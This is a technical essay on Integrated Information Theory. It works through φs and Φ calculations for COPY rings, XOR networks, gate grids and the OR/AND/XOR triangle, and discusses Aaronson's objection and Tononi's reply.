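Albantakis and colleagues remark that adding units to the ring would not change its φs. By their formulas, this is exactly true only without noise. The weakest cut goes through two wires however long the ring is, but the first factor is the probability that every unit copies correctly, which, with noise, shrinks with each unit added.

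| Units in the ring | φs without noise | φs when each unit is right with probability 0.982 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.88 |
| 6 | 2 | 1.75 |
| 12 | 2 | 1.57 |
| 24 | 2 | 1.26 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.32 |

An error anywhere in the system reduces the information of the whole, even if it occurs far from the cut. *System Integrated Information* has an example with four interconnected units. When all four are deterministic, the system's cause information and effect information are each 4 ibits. When one unit takes its expected state only 60% of the time, both values fall to 1.95 ibits.

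A noisy ring is still a complex at any length. Removing one unit turns the ring into a chain, which has zero integrated information, so no smaller set of units has as much as the whole ring.

### Why the ring has a small Φ

The six-unit ring has a Φ of 7.65 ibits, while a six-unit lattice in the same paper has 11,452. The ring's value can be calculated by hand. Each unit specifies the previous state of its predecessor and the next state of its successor, each with a value of 0.982 × 0.974 = 0.956 ibits. The six distinctions, one per unit, add up to 5.74 ibits.

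Groups of units add no further distinctions. No two units in the ring share a source or a target, so every joint cause or effect reduces to those of single units.

There are also few relations. Only two distinctions cover each unit, those of its two neighbours. For example, B's effect and D's cause are both on C. The two distinctions form a relation if they specify C in the same state, which requires B and D to be in the same state now. Six pairs of units are two places apart. In state Abcdef, A differs from the other unit in both of its pairs, so only the remaining four pairs form relations. Each distinction covers two units and shares one of them, so each relation has a value of half of 0.956, or 0.478 ibits, and the four add 1.91. Adding this to the 5.74 from the distinctions gives the published 7.65.

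If all six units were off, all six pairs would agree and Φ would rise to 8.61 ibits, while φs would stay the same.

Albantakis and colleagues attribute the low Φ to the lack of cross-connections. This is right for a fixed number of units, but a ring's Φ has no upper limit under the formulas. In a noiseless ring of three or more COPY gates, all in the same state, each gate adds 1 ibit for its distinction and 0.5 for relations. A ring of 7,700 gates would have a Φ of 11,550 ibits, slightly more than the six-unit lattice, even though its φs would still be 2 and each gate would only repeat its neighbour. The theory uses Φ to measure the quantity of consciousness, so a sufficiently long and reliable loop of wire and repeaters would rank above a densely connected circuit.

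The theory also applies its analysis of rings to loops in the brain. Many pathways run from the cortex through the basal ganglia and thalamus and back to the cortex. Albantakis and colleagues say these loops are critical for many cognitive functions but do not appear to contribute directly to experience. Their explanation is that a loop that begins and ends in a large lattice has a much weaker cut than the lattice, so the lattice forms the main complex and excludes the loop. This fits the results for small networks, but no one can calculate φs for the real structures.

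### A single unit that copies itself

The shortest loop is a single COPY gate, A, that reads its own output. If A is 1 now, it was 1 at the previous step and will be 1 at the next. Each of these states has a probability of ½ by chance, so the cause information and effect information are both 1 ibit.

A monad has no parts to separate, so *Intrinsic cause-effect power* defines all of the monad's intrinsic information as integrated. A therefore has a φs of 1 ibit under the 2023 formulas.

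A's one distinction has A as both its cause and its effect, in the same state, so there is also one relation. The distinction and the relation each contribute 1 ibit, so Φ is 2. McQueen and colleagues describe the monad as the simplest conscious system in IIT 4.0. Their example is a NOT gate that takes its own output as input, so it flips at every step. A NOT gate at 0 was at 1 one step earlier and will be at 1 one step later, so its cause and effect also agree, and it has the same Φ as the COPY gate, which never changes state.

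In most circuits drawn as gates and wires, few gates could be monads, because a gate's output usually goes elsewhere.

### Which units make up the loop

The same device can be described as a monad or as a two-unit loop. McQueen and colleagues propose building such a device from two photons in optical cables. The cables cross without touching and feed back into themselves, so the photons exchange places at every step. Horizontal polarization stands for 0 and vertical for 1.

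If the units are the photons, each one's polarization depends only on its own past, and the device is two separate self-copying units, each with a φs of 1. If the units are the two places, A and B, the polarization at each place determines the next polarization at the other, and the device is a single complex with a φs of 2, even though the photons never interact.

McQueen and colleagues choose the places as the units, based on the principle of maximal existence. This extends the principle from the choice among sets and grains to the choice between rival accounts of what the units are. Their choice also depends on the tie rule. If the rule selected the smaller loss, the pair would score 1, the same as each photon, and the principle would not favor either account.

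The example is awkward for the theory either way. If the places are chosen as the variables, the theory assigns a joint experience to two objects that have no influence on each other. If the photons are chosen instead, the transition table alone doesn't determine what is conscious. That also depends on a reason for preferring some variables to others, which the formulas don't provide because they take the variables as given.

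### The objection that trivial loops count as conscious

Albantakis and colleagues hold that the theory's physical conditions are both necessary and sufficient for consciousness, and they set no minimum size or minimum Φ. Under the 2023 formulas, two ideal COPY gates in a loop are therefore conscious, even in state 00, where neither gate ever changes. The same paper says that a system at a fixed point is "dynamically 'dead'" but may still have an experience.

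Proponents such as Tononi and Koch, in their 2015 paper, accept that consciousness is graded and can occur in some very simple systems. McQueen and colleagues, who use the theory without endorsing it, call the pair minimally conscious by the theory's standards and leave open what its experience might be like. On this view, calling the pair conscious implies very little, because it has only two distinctions and two relations, none of which is a thought, feeling, memory or sense of self.

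Critics use the same result as a reductio. They argue that if a theory implies that two gates passing a bit back and forth have an experience, it has mistaken some other property for consciousness. Such loops are also extremely common. A standard memory cell in a computer chip holds its bit in two NOT gates that feed each other, and if one treats these as ideal units that update together, they score the same as the COPY pair. The theory would thus imply that single memory cells are conscious, while a feedforward network of any size is not. Albantakis and colleagues suggest that the parts of a person's brain outside the main complex might also form a large number of much smaller complexes, each of which would be a separate conscious entity in the same head.

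The reductio is only as strong as one's certainty that two gates have no experience. Nothing about the gates can confirm this, because they cannot report anything and behaviour does not count as evidence under IIT. Proponents reply that intuitions about unfamiliar systems are a poor guide, and that one should test the theory on human brains and then extrapolate.

Human data can support only part of that extrapolation. The experiments compare wakefulness and dreaming with dreamless sleep and anaesthesia, so they concern large networks whose integration rises and falls. They would equally support a theory that kept every formula of IIT but added that consciousness begins only above some value of Φ, well below that of a sleeping brain. That theory would not count the pair as conscious.

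The case against such a threshold therefore comes from the axioms. Albantakis and colleagues argue that no further physical property is required because none belongs to every conceivable experience. They point out that people can conceive of experiences without space, time or a self, and that meditation, dreams and drugs sometimes produce them. But those experiences still occur in human brains. No one has had an experience made of two distinctions, and it is hard to see how introspection could establish that one is possible. A reader who doubts that the axioms are complete, or that their physical counterparts are enough to produce an experience, has no reason to accept the result for the pair.

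Three of the theory's developers have since changed the formula so that ideal COPY loops score 0. In *Intrinsic cause-effect power*, William Mayner, William Marshall and Tononi argue that a deterministic COPY unit at 1 has no alternative available to it. An experimenter can set it to 0, but left to itself it stays at 1, so it cannot make a difference to itself. They add a quantity called intrinsic differentiation, which is −log₂ of the probability of the selected cause or effect state. φs cannot exceed this quantity, which is 0 when the probability is 1, so the self-copying gate, the pair and the noiseless ring of any length all score 0. The pair's new score contradicts McQueen and colleagues' claim that its non-zero score is robust across versions of IIT.

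Loops of noisy COPY gates still have a positive φs under the revision. The six-unit ring drops from 1.75 to 0.16 ibits. Lengthening the ring now raises φs, because more noisy units leave more alternatives open, up to a maximum of 0.98 ibits at 38 units. Physical gates are never perfectly reliable, so the revision makes the φs of a real loop very small but not zero. A pair of COPY gates that each err once in a million steps has a φs of about 0.000003 ibits, and the pair is still a complex because the theory sets no minimum above zero.

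## Three XOR gates, and large grids of simple gates

In a ring of COPY gates, every cause and effect belongs to a single gate. But in a network of three XOR gates that each read the other two, only groups of gates have effects. Figures in this section without a named source are hand calculations using the 2023 formulas of IIT 4.0, unless the text gives another version.

Gate A outputs B XOR C, gate B outputs A XOR C, and gate C outputs A XOR B. With the state written in the order ABC, the full table is:

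| State now | A next | B next | C next | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 000 |
| 001 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 110 |
| 010 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 101 |
| 011 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 011 |
| 100 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 011 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 101 |
| 110 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 110 |
| 111 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 000 |

The last column contains only four states: 000, 011, 101 and 110. Each gate feeds two others, so each 1 flips two outputs. The number of 1s in the next state is therefore always even, and the network can never reach the four states with an odd number of 1s. Each reachable state has two predecessors, itself and the state with every bit reversed, because reversing both inputs of an XOR gate leaves its output the same. From any starting state, the network stops changing after at most one step.

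### The network in state 000

State 000 leads to itself with probability 1. Two of the eight states lead to 000, so its probability by chance is ¼, and the effect information is 1 × log₂(1 ÷ ¼) = 2 ibits. The previous state was 000 or 111 with equal probability, so the selectivity factor for the cause is ½. The logarithm is again 2, so the cause information is ½ × 2 = 1 ibit.

The state 000 can follow 111 as well as 000, which halves its cause information. Only an intervention can put the network in 111, so someone who watched the network after its first step would see 000 follow only 000, and would calculate its cause information as 2 ibits.

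The other three reachable states give the same two values. In networks of AND gates, the values vary more from state to state. Balduzzi and Tononi (2008) analyzed three AND gates with the same wiring in *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems*, using an earlier version of the theory that measured only how far the present state narrows down the past. State 001 has one possible predecessor and generates 3 bits, while 000 has four and generates 1 bit. By the same measure, the XOR network generates 2 bits in every state it can reach.

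In an unreachable state such as 111, the cause formula fails because it divides by a probability of zero. An experimenter can put the network in state 111, but the network can't reach it on its own. The state therefore has no cause within the network, and φs is 0. φs would still be 0 if occasional errors made 111 reachable. If errors are rare, the most likely explanation for 111 is that one gate gave the wrong output. Cutting that gate's inputs replaces them with noise, which makes the present state more probable, so the cut causes no loss.

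Counting the gates that a partition affects is enough to find φs for state 000. Noise on either input of an XOR gate makes its output random, so each affected gate adds 1 ibit to the effect loss. It adds 0.5 ibit to the cause loss because of the selectivity factor.

| Connections cut | Gates affected | Cause loss | Effect loss | Possible connections | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| inputs to A | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0.25 |
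| outputs from A | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| inputs to A and B | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0.25 |
| all connections | 3 | 1.5 | 3 | 6 | 0.25 |

Three of these cuts share the lowest ratio, and the tie rule selects the largest raw loss, so φs is 1.5 ibits. Oddly, this is more than the network's cause information of 1 ibit. The intact network produces 000 by chance a quarter of the time, because its outputs are correlated. Independent noise on all three gates produces 000 only an eighth of the time, so comparing with noise shows a bigger difference than comparing with chance.

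The whole network is the complex. A single gate scores 0 because it takes no input from itself. A pair such as AB also scores 0 under the published rule for background units, because C was equally likely to have been 0 or 1 a step earlier, and that uncertainty masks any influence A and B have on each other. Under the rule in the 2022 preprint, C would stay at 0, A and B would copy each other, and the pair would score 2 ibits. But all three pairs would then overlap and tie, which would rule them out, so the whole network would still be the complex.

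### Which mechanisms exist

If gate A is 0, its two inputs must have been equal, which gives it the same 0.5-ibit cause as any XOR output. But A has no effect, because one input to B or C does not constrain that gate's output when the other input is random. A is therefore not a mechanism.

Two gates do have an effect, because A and B together determine the next state of C. This effect is 1 ibit, and noise on either gate destroys it. A and B also have a joint cause. A = 0 means that B and C were in the same previous state, and B = 0 means that A and C were too, so all three gates were in the same state.

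PyPhi's documentation page *XOR Network* works through this example under IIT 3.0. The major complex is the whole network, with a Φ of 1.875. It has three concepts, one for each pair of gates, and each has a φ of 0.5. Each concept's cause covers all three gates, and its effect is on the one gate outside the pair.

The published Φ can be recalculated from these figures. Every one-way cut through the network destroys all three concepts. For each concept, IIT 3.0 multiplies φ by the distance to a concept that constrains nothing. On the cause side, the probability is split equally between 000 and 111. Spreading it evenly over all eight states moves six eighths of it by one bit, so the distance is 0.75. On the effect side, changing a certain 0 to an even chance of 0 or 1 moves half the probability by one bit, so the distance is 0.5.

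Φ (IIT 3.0) = 3 × 0.5 × (0.75 + 0.5) = 1.875

According to the PyPhi page, the single gates do not exist intrinsically, because intrinsic existence requires irreducible causes and effects within the system, and the single gates have no such effects. Gates sitting on a table would plainly exist, but only extrinsically, meaning for an observer who can touch and manipulate them. Each single gate still has a place in the structure as the effect of the other two.

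The group of all three gates fails in IIT 3.0 for a different reason. Once B and C are known to be 0, the state of A adds nothing to what can be inferred about the past. (The page's explanation says that the gates must all have been off. Its own figures give all off or all on.)

The 2023 formulas reverse this result for the group of three. They measure how much the previous state raised the probability of the present one. Noise on A's inputs would halve the probability that A is 0, however much information B and C provide, so A now counts. The group has a φd of 1 ibit, and each pair has 0.5. If 000 is chosen as the cause state, the four distinctions and their 15 relations give a Φ of 9.5 ibits. A ring of three ideal COPY gates, all at 0, has a higher φs of 2 ibits but a Φ of only 4.5, because its gates have no joint causes or effects.

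### Aaronson's objection

The XOR triangle is small, so a defender of IIT can say that whatever experience it has is negligible. In May 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)* that this defence fails for larger networks, because the theory assigns unlimited consciousness to systems that do nothing but simple arithmetic. He rejected the claim that a large Φ is sufficient for consciousness, but allowed that it might be necessary.

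Aaronson used his own compact definition of Φ, which he based on Tononi's earlier papers and not on IIT 3.0. It works as follows:

- Divide the units into two parts. Hold the second part at its present values and give the first part random values.
- Measure the entropy of the second part's next state, which is the number of bits needed to describe its uncertainty. Do the same in the other direction and add the two results.
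- For each division, divide this sum by the number of units in the smaller part. The division with the lowest ratio is the weakest one, and Φ is its sum before dividing.

In the XOR triangle in state 000, giving A a random value makes B and C both take that value, which is 1 bit of entropy. Giving B and C random values makes A random, which is another bit. Φ is therefore 2 bits by this definition.

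Aaronson's main example has n units. Each holds a whole number from 0 to p − 1, where p is a prime much larger than n, and all arithmetic is modulo p, so only the remainder after division by p is kept. At each step the system multiplies its list of numbers by a Vandermonde matrix, whose entry in row i and column j is i to the power j − 1. With two units and p = 5, the pair (x, y) becomes (x + y, x + 2y), so (3, 4) becomes (2, 1). If x is random and y is fixed, the second unit's next value is equally likely to be any of the five numbers, which gives log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. If y is random and x is fixed, the first unit's next value gives the same amount. Φ is the sum, about 4.6 bits.

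For larger n, the matrix makes the two parts of any division of the units affect each other as much as the size of the smaller part allows. All divisions then have the same ratio, 2 log₂ p, but the sums in the numerator range from 2 log₂ p to n log₂ p, so Φ is undefined. Aaronson could not find a rule for ties in Tononi's papers.

To break the tie, Aaronson kept only the first half of the matrix's rows and used each row twice. The weakest division now puts the duplicates together, with half the units on each side, and Φ is (n ÷ 2) × log₂ p, which is half the information the system holds. He pointed out that he had raised Φ to a definite, large value by reducing integration, and took this as a sign that the definition was not robust. He argued that with about 10¹⁴ units, Φ would exceed any plausible upper bound for a human brain.

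Multiplying by this matrix evaluates a polynomial at n points. Reed–Solomon codes, which correct errors on CDs and DVDs, use the same operation. The operation is useful because it mixes information well, but people don't treat that as evidence that DVD players are conscious.

Aaronson also proposed sparser networks, which answer a possible objection that a real machine would need many gates for the multiplication, each connected to only a few others, and that Φ might be low for the gates themselves. In an expander graph, every group of units on one side connects to a larger group on the other, up to the size of the whole side, even though each unit has only a few wires, perhaps three. Aaronson accepted that the brain might be an expander, but denied that every expander is a brain. In a comment below the post, he suggested XOR gates for the units, as in low-density parity-check codes. He did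 not prove that Φ is large for such a network, but wrote that he felt safe in asserting that one with a large Φ could be built.

One objection to Aaronson's examples is that they turn an input into an output and stop, and later versions of the theory assign zero integrated information to a network without feedback. His remedy is to feed each output back in as the next input. A reader also objected that large expanders are hard to build because there is too little space for the wires. Aaronson agreed, but noted that brains face the same constraint, so it cannot favour them.

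### Tononi accepts the conclusion

Tononi wrote a 14-page reply, *Why Scott should stare at a blank wall and reconsider (or, the conscious grid)*, and let Aaronson publish it. According to Aaronson's *Giulio Tononi and Me*, Tononi noted that Aaronson's calculation did not use IIT 3.0 but set this aside. Tononi accepted that a large expander of XOR gates would be conscious, and added that even a flat square grid of XOR gates would be enough.

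By Aaronson's measure, a square grid of n gates has a Φ on the order of √n, because noise from one half reaches only the gates along the border with the other half. A grid of 1,000 by 1,000 gates has 1,000 gates along each side of that border, so the two halves exchange about 2,000 bits. A line of a million gates has only one gate next to its midpoint on each side, so its Φ stays at about 2 bits however long the line is. The grid has the same Φ even if none of its gates ever changes state. *A bit more fun with Integrated Information Theory* (Pruss, 2024) uses the case in which every gate stays at 0.

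Tononi's position was not a sudden concession. Six years earlier, Balduzzi and Tononi had stated that lattices can generate high integrated information, though inefficiently.

Much of the dispute is about what counts as evidence. Tononi argued that science often overturns common sense, as when people learned that the Earth orbits the Sun, so the fact that a conscious grid seems absurd is only weak evidence against the theory. Aaronson replied that a definition has to get the clear cases right before anyone can trust it on the unclear ones. If a new thermometer gives a lower reading in boiling water than in ice, we replace the thermometer. He counts an awake person as clearly conscious, and a rock, a wall or an error-correcting code as clearly not.

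Adam McKenty, a reader of the exchange, pointed out a weakness in the comparison. People can feel heat in many objects, but each person directly observes consciousness in only one. Someone who had felt heat only in an electric kettle might conclude that a frying pan cannot be hot, because it has no plug. Aaronson accepted the point and restated his claim to say that his clear cases concern the observable signs of consciousness, such as intelligence. That considerably weakens his objection to IIT, which denies that such signs settle whether a system is conscious. The grid then shows that a system can have high Φ without being intelligent, which proponents already accept.

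Tononi also cited the cerebellum, which has about 69 billion neurons, over four times as many as the cerebral cortex, yet removing it hardly affects a person's consciousness. IIT's explanation is that the cerebellum's basic modules lack sideways connections to one another. Aaronson called the argument ironic. He wrote that if we can't assume a grid is unconscious, we can't assume the cerebellum is unconscious either, since it might have a separate experience that it cannot report.

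Tononi has the stronger argument on a narrower claim. Patients without a cerebellum can still describe their experience, which is evidence that the cerebellum contributes little to the consciousness they report. This gives some support to a theory that predicts it. But findings of this kind concern which parts of a brain contribute to reported experience, so they don't bear directly on a grid of gates, which makes no reports.

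Tononi uses the blank wall in his title to make the conclusion seem less strange. Someone who stares at a blank wall experiences many places at once, each left or right of others, above or below them, near or far. Tononi argued that something physical must account for all these relations, and that a grid has the right causal structure whether its units are on or off. On this view, the grid would experience something like empty two-dimensional space, without thoughts or pain.

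Aaronson objected that seeing a wall is different from being one, and that a rope also looks extended and ordered, yet a line of gates has almost no Φ. Albantakis and colleagues later explained more precisely how order could arise. A system can place units a, b and c in sequence only if it has distinctions for overlapping pairs, such as ab and bc, as well as for single units. Their account ties spatial experience to a specific pattern of distinctions, which a ring of COPY gates lacks, but it does not show that a system with this pattern experiences anything.

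It is also unclear what more consciousness would mean. A contributor to Scientific American's *Consciousness and "Crazyism"* points out that a grid with ten times a person's Φ would presumably not have ten times as many experiences, or hear sounds ten times as loud. In IIT 4.0, the theory's proponents answer that Φ adds up the distinctions and relations in a single experience. This defines the number, but a reader still cannot compare it with anything felt. *The integrated information theory of consciousness* (2021) makes a related criticism, that Φ measures how effectively a network transfers information globally and that equating this with consciousness is a mistake.

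### The grid under the 2023 formulas

The √n estimate applies to the older measure. In IIT 4.0, having many possible predecessors reduces the score, and a square grid of XOR gates has a great many. Suppose each gate reads its neighbours above, below, left and right, and outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1. If every gate is now 0, each gate must have had an even number of neighbours at 1 in the previous state. The top row of that state can have any pattern, and this requirement then fixes the rows below it one by one. In a square grid, the gates in the bottom row always meet the requirement too.

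A grid of 20 by 20 gates therefore has 2²⁰ possible predecessors, about a million, and each has a selectivity of about one in a million. Even cutting every wire gives a cause loss of less than 0.0004 ibits, so φs is smaller still.

Adding one row of gates, to make a 20 by 21 grid, raises φs to about 17 ibits. The only top row that satisfies the requirement at the bottom is now all zeros, and the selectivity is 1. The weakest partition puts noise on the inputs of a diagonal line of 17 gates that separates one corner from the rest of the grid.

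Grids with a single predecessor support Aaronson's objection under the newer formulas, since their φs grows in proportion to the length of a side. This growth is unlimited only if the gates are perfect. If each gate errs once in a million steps, φs peaks at roughly 350 ibits for about half a million gates and then falls, because the chance that every gate works correctly shrinks as the grid grows. Under the 2025 revision in *Intrinsic cause-effect power*, an ideal grid of any size scores 0, as ideal COPY loops do. None of these changes were aimed at the XOR grid, and a critic can look for other wiring that scores well under each new formula.

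The sensitivity to a single row is hard to reconcile with the claim that φs measures how unified a thing is. The two grids look almost the same, every gate follows the same rule, and neither grid is doing anything. The difference in φs comes from which hypothetical past states would have led to the present one.

### A six-unit lattice

A 420-gate grid has 2⁴²⁰ − 1 possible mechanisms, too many to analyze fully. The six-unit lattice of Albantakis and colleagues is small enough to analyze completely. Its units are noisy threshold units, which become more likely to turn on as their weighted inputs increase. Of the 63 distinctions possible with six units, the lattice has 27, while the ring of six noisy COPY gates has 6. When both are in state Abcdef, the lattice has about 1,500 times the ring's Φ.

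Neighbouring units in the lattice share inputs and targets, so groups of them have causes and effects that no single unit has. The resulting distinctions overlap heavily, and the number of relations can roughly double with each new distinction. Each relation contributes less than 0.01 ibits on average, but there are so many that they make up nearly all of the lattice's Φ.

For a given number of units, then, the pattern of connections largely determines the score. Size still matters, since a long enough COPY ring can score higher than the lattice. Φ can also differ enormously between networks with similar φs values, because a modest number of extra distinctions can produce millions of relations.

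### What this implies for digital hardware

The formulas use only the transition table, so a neuron and a transistor circuit with the same table would get the same value. A chip with XOR gates physically wired as a suitable grid could have a high φs under the 2023 formulas, if the gates are the right units and are reliable enough. Tononi's reply to Aaronson commits him to the same conclusion for a grid with no program, no memory of events and no behaviour.

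Tononi and Koch nevertheless predict that digital computers would experience next to nothing, however intelligently they behave. Within IIT, that prediction has to rest on how computers are wired, not on the simplicity of their gates or their binary outputs. Engineers usually divide electronic devices into modules with few connections between them, which makes weak partitions easy to find, but a manufacturer could design a device differently. The theory thus implies that a chip built as an idle grid could be far more conscious than a conventional processor running the most capable software.

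## The OR, AND and XOR triangle

Most of the circuits so far repeat a single type of gate. Oizumi and colleagues explain IIT 3.0 with a triangle of three different gates. A is an OR gate that reads B and C, B is an AND gate that reads A and C, and C is an XOR gate that reads A and B. Figures in this section without a named source are hand calculations. With the state written in the order ABC, the full table is:

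| State now | A next (OR) | B next (AND) | C next (XOR) | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 000 |
| 001 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 010 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 101 |
| 011 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 101 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 001 |
| 101 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 111 |
| 110 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 111 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 110 |

The paper analyzes state 100, in which only the OR gate is on. This state leads to 001 and has two possible predecessors, 001 and 110. The network ends up alternating between 100 and 001 from every starting state except 000, which never changes. No state leads to 010 or 011.

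### Six concepts in the 2014 version

Three gates form seven possible mechanisms, and six of them are concepts in state 100. PyPhi's *IIT 3.0 Paper (2014)*, a documentation page that reruns the paper's figures, gives their values:

| Mechanism | φ (IIT 3.0) | When noise replaces the wires from A and B to C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.167 | unchanged |
| B | 0.167 | unchanged |
| C | 0.25 | lost |
| AB | 0.25 | lost |
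| BC | 0.333 | lost |
| AC | 0 | never a concept |
| ABC | 0.5 | lost |

The value for A is its cause value, 1/6 (about 0.167), because this is smaller than its effect value, 0.25. Since A is on, B and C cannot both have been off, which leaves three possible input pairs with a probability of ⅓ each. Cutting the link between A and C changes this distribution, and restoring it means moving a probability of 1/6 by one bit. The effect value is 0.25 because A raises the probability that the AND gate will turn on from ¼ to ½.

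AC fails because A adds nothing to the effect of C. C is 0, so the AND gate will output 0 whatever the value of A. A also feeds the XOR gate, but the analysis gives that gate's other input, B, random values, so the gate's output is random too.

The effect value of the group of all three gates depends on the choice of purview. Over all three units, the group has a cause value of 0.5 but an effect value of only 0.25, because the AND gate's next state is easy to predict without the mechanism. Dropping the AND gate (B) from the effect purview raises the effect value to 0.5, and the method uses this higher value.

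The least harmful partition replaces the wires from A and B to C with noise. It destroys four concepts but leaves those of A and B unchanged, since A and B still affect each other. PyPhi gives Φ as 1.916665 for this cut.

The result can be checked without recalculating every concept. The same page reports a conceptual information of 2.111, which is the sum, over all six concepts, of φ times the distance to a concept that constrains nothing. A and B are each at a distance of ⅓ on the cause side and ¼ on the effect side. Since the cut does not affect them, their share comes off the total:

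Φ (IIT 3.0) = 2.111 − 2 × 1/6 × (⅓ + ¼) = 1.917

The paper's figure also contains three units outside the triangle, D, E and F, in state 010. Oizumi and colleagues treat them as background conditions when they analyze the triangle. Any candidate system that includes one or more of them has a Φ of 0, because none is strongly integrated with the rest. In PyPhi's version, D sends input to A but receives none, E receives input from B but has no outputs, and F has no connections.

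Smaller sets also have a lower Φ than the triangle. With B held at 0, A and C copy each other, and a loop of two COPY gates has a Φ of 1 in IIT 3.0. The triangle has a Φ of 1.92, so it is the complex.

In another figure, Oizumi and colleagues embed the triangle in a network of twelve units. The triangle remains the major complex, and the pairs DE and FG form minor complexes. PyPhi's rerun, which leaves out five units that belong to no complex, gives the same Φ for the triangle and 0.069 for FG, but DE is no longer a complex, even though its gates and wiring are unchanged. The 2014 analysis fixed background units at their actual previous states when evaluating causes, while PyPhi now uses only their current states.

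### The same state in IIT 4.0

State 100 always leads to 001, and no other state leads there, so its effect information is log₂ 8 = 3 ibits. Two of the eight possible states lead to 100, which gives a chance probability of ¼ and a selectivity of ½. The cause information of 100 is therefore ½ × log₂ 4 = 1 ibit.

The OR and AND gates are the weak points because each is now in its more common output state, with A at 1 and B at 0. Noise on the inputs of either gate therefore reduces the probability of its present state only from 1 to ¾. The cause loss is ½ × log₂(4/3), or about 0.21 ibits.

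| Gates whose inputs become noise | Cause loss | Effect loss | Possible connections | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.21 | 2 | 2 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.21 | 0.42 | 2 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0.25 |
| A and B | 0.42 | 2.42 | 4 | 0.10 |
| all three | 0.92 | 3.42 | 6 | 0.15 |

The remaining partitions all have ratios above 0.10. Cutting A's inputs, B's inputs, or both sets of inputs gives the same lowest ratio, so the tie rule selects the partition with the largest raw loss. The triangle's φs is therefore log₂(4/3), about 0.415 ibits. If the rule selected the smallest loss, φs would be half that.

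The structure inside the triangle changes too, and at least two of the 2014 concepts are not distinctions in IIT 4.0. The OR gate alone makes the AND gate more likely to turn on, but the AND gate will stay off, so this effect does not match the effect state of the whole system. The pair AB loses its joint cause because, in every state that could have produced A = 1 and B = 0, a different single input is enough to determine each output, and cutting the other links makes no difference. IIT 3.0 found a joint cause of A and B because it compared whole distributions of past states, whereas IIT 4.0 uses the selected state.

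### Which gates form the complex

Two COPY gates have a φs of 2 ibits, far more than the triangle's 0.415. If holding B at 0 turns A and C into such a pair, the pair should replace the triangle as the complex. The result depends on how the analyst treats B's past.

Albantakis and colleagues (2023) infer B's past from the present state of the whole network, which could have followed 001 or 110. B was therefore equally likely to have been 0 or 1, so the XOR gate's output is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever A was. Cutting the wire from A to C then causes no loss on the cause side, and the pair AC has a φs of 0. The pair BC also has a φs of 0, because A's past is just as uncertain. The pair AB has a φs of 0 because of the effect side, where C is now 0 and will keep the AND gate's output at 0. Single gates score 0 because none takes its own output as an input, so the whole triangle is the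 complex.

Under the 2022 preprint's rule, which keeps B at 0 in the past as well, AC scores 2 ibits, but so does BC, because with A at 1, B copies C and C inverts B. Since the two pairs tie and share C, the method excludes both and again identifies the triangle as the complex. A slightly unreliable AND gate would break the tie, leaving AC as the complex.

The published rule has a stranger consequence if a fourth unit, E, is added that copies B and sends no output to other units. E's state then matches B's state one step earlier, which determines the previous state of the whole triangle.

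| Recorder | Previous state of ABC | φs of AC | φs of BC | φs of ABC | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 001 or 110 | 0 | 0 | 0.415 | ABC |
| E is 0 | 001 | 2 | 0 | 0.415 | AC |
| E is 1 | 110 | 0 | 2 | 0.415 | BC |

If E is 0, B was 0 and still is, so A and C are two COPY gates with no uncertainty about their past. If E is 1, A was 1 and still is, and B and C form the loop. E has no effect on anything in the circuit, so it belongs to no complex in either case, but its state determines which gates count as a conscious entity under the theory.

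PyPhi's version of the 2014 figure already contains such a recorder. Its unit E repeats B and is on, which implies that the previous state was 110. But the PyPhi documentation's page of ready-made networks gives the previous state in the paper's example as 001, with only the XOR gate on. This discrepancy does not affect the published Φ, because PyPhi's current implementation of IIT 3.0 does not infer the past of background units. In IIT 4.0, the choice of previous state would determine which of two complexes results.

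The dependence on E is hard to reconcile with the requirement that a system's cause–effect power be intrinsic. A defender of the theory could reply that it applies to the complete state of the world, which would nearly always contain traces of a gate's past. But then the result for an isolated triangle is a poor guide to any triangle someone builds, because the complex would depend on what the surroundings record.

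The complex also changes as the circuit runs, even without a recorder. State 100 leads to 001, whose only predecessor is 100, so B was 0 and remains 0. In state 001, A and C form a loop with a φs of 2 ibits, compared with 0.83 for the whole triangle. The next step returns the network to 100, and the triangle is the complex again. Under the published rule, the AND gate is therefore part of the conscious entity only at every other step, although its output stays at 0.

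### Replacing the AND gate with a COPY gate

PyPhi's introductory network differs from the triangle only in gate B, which copies C and has no wire from A. This changes only the two rows of the table in which A is 0 and C is 1. State 001 now leads to 110, and 011 leads to 111. State 100 still leads to 001, but its only possible predecessor is now 110.

For this state, PyPhi reports a Φ of 2.3125 and four concepts in IIT 3.0. The circuit has lost a wire and two concepts, A and BC, yet its Φ is higher than the triangle's 1.92. Concept A is lost because A now feeds only the XOR gate, which masks the effect of any single input. BC is lost because B and C no longer share a source, so they have no joint cause. Among the remaining concepts, the φ of B rises from 0.167 to 0.25 because the COPY gate's state fixes its input exactly. The φ of C doubles from 0.25 to 0.5 because C now raises the probability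 of B's next state from a chance level of ½ to certainty.

Under IIT 4.0, the cause information rises from 1 to 3 ibits because the previous state is no longer in doubt, but the φs of the three gates together stays at 0.415 ibits. The weakest cut is now the one through the OR gate's inputs, with no tie. The certainty about the past also gives the pair BC a φs of 2 ibits, for the same reason as when E was 1. Under the published rule, the complex is therefore only the COPY and XOR gates. Under the preprint's rule, AC and BC would tie as before, and the complex would be all three gates.

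### A survey of all three-gate combinations

Virmani and Nagaraj (2016), in *A Compression-Complexity Measure of Integrated Information*, calculated the IIT 3.0 Φ of all ten possible triangles of AND, OR and XOR gates. They analyzed each triangle in all eight states with an early version of PyPhi. Each gate takes input only from the other two.

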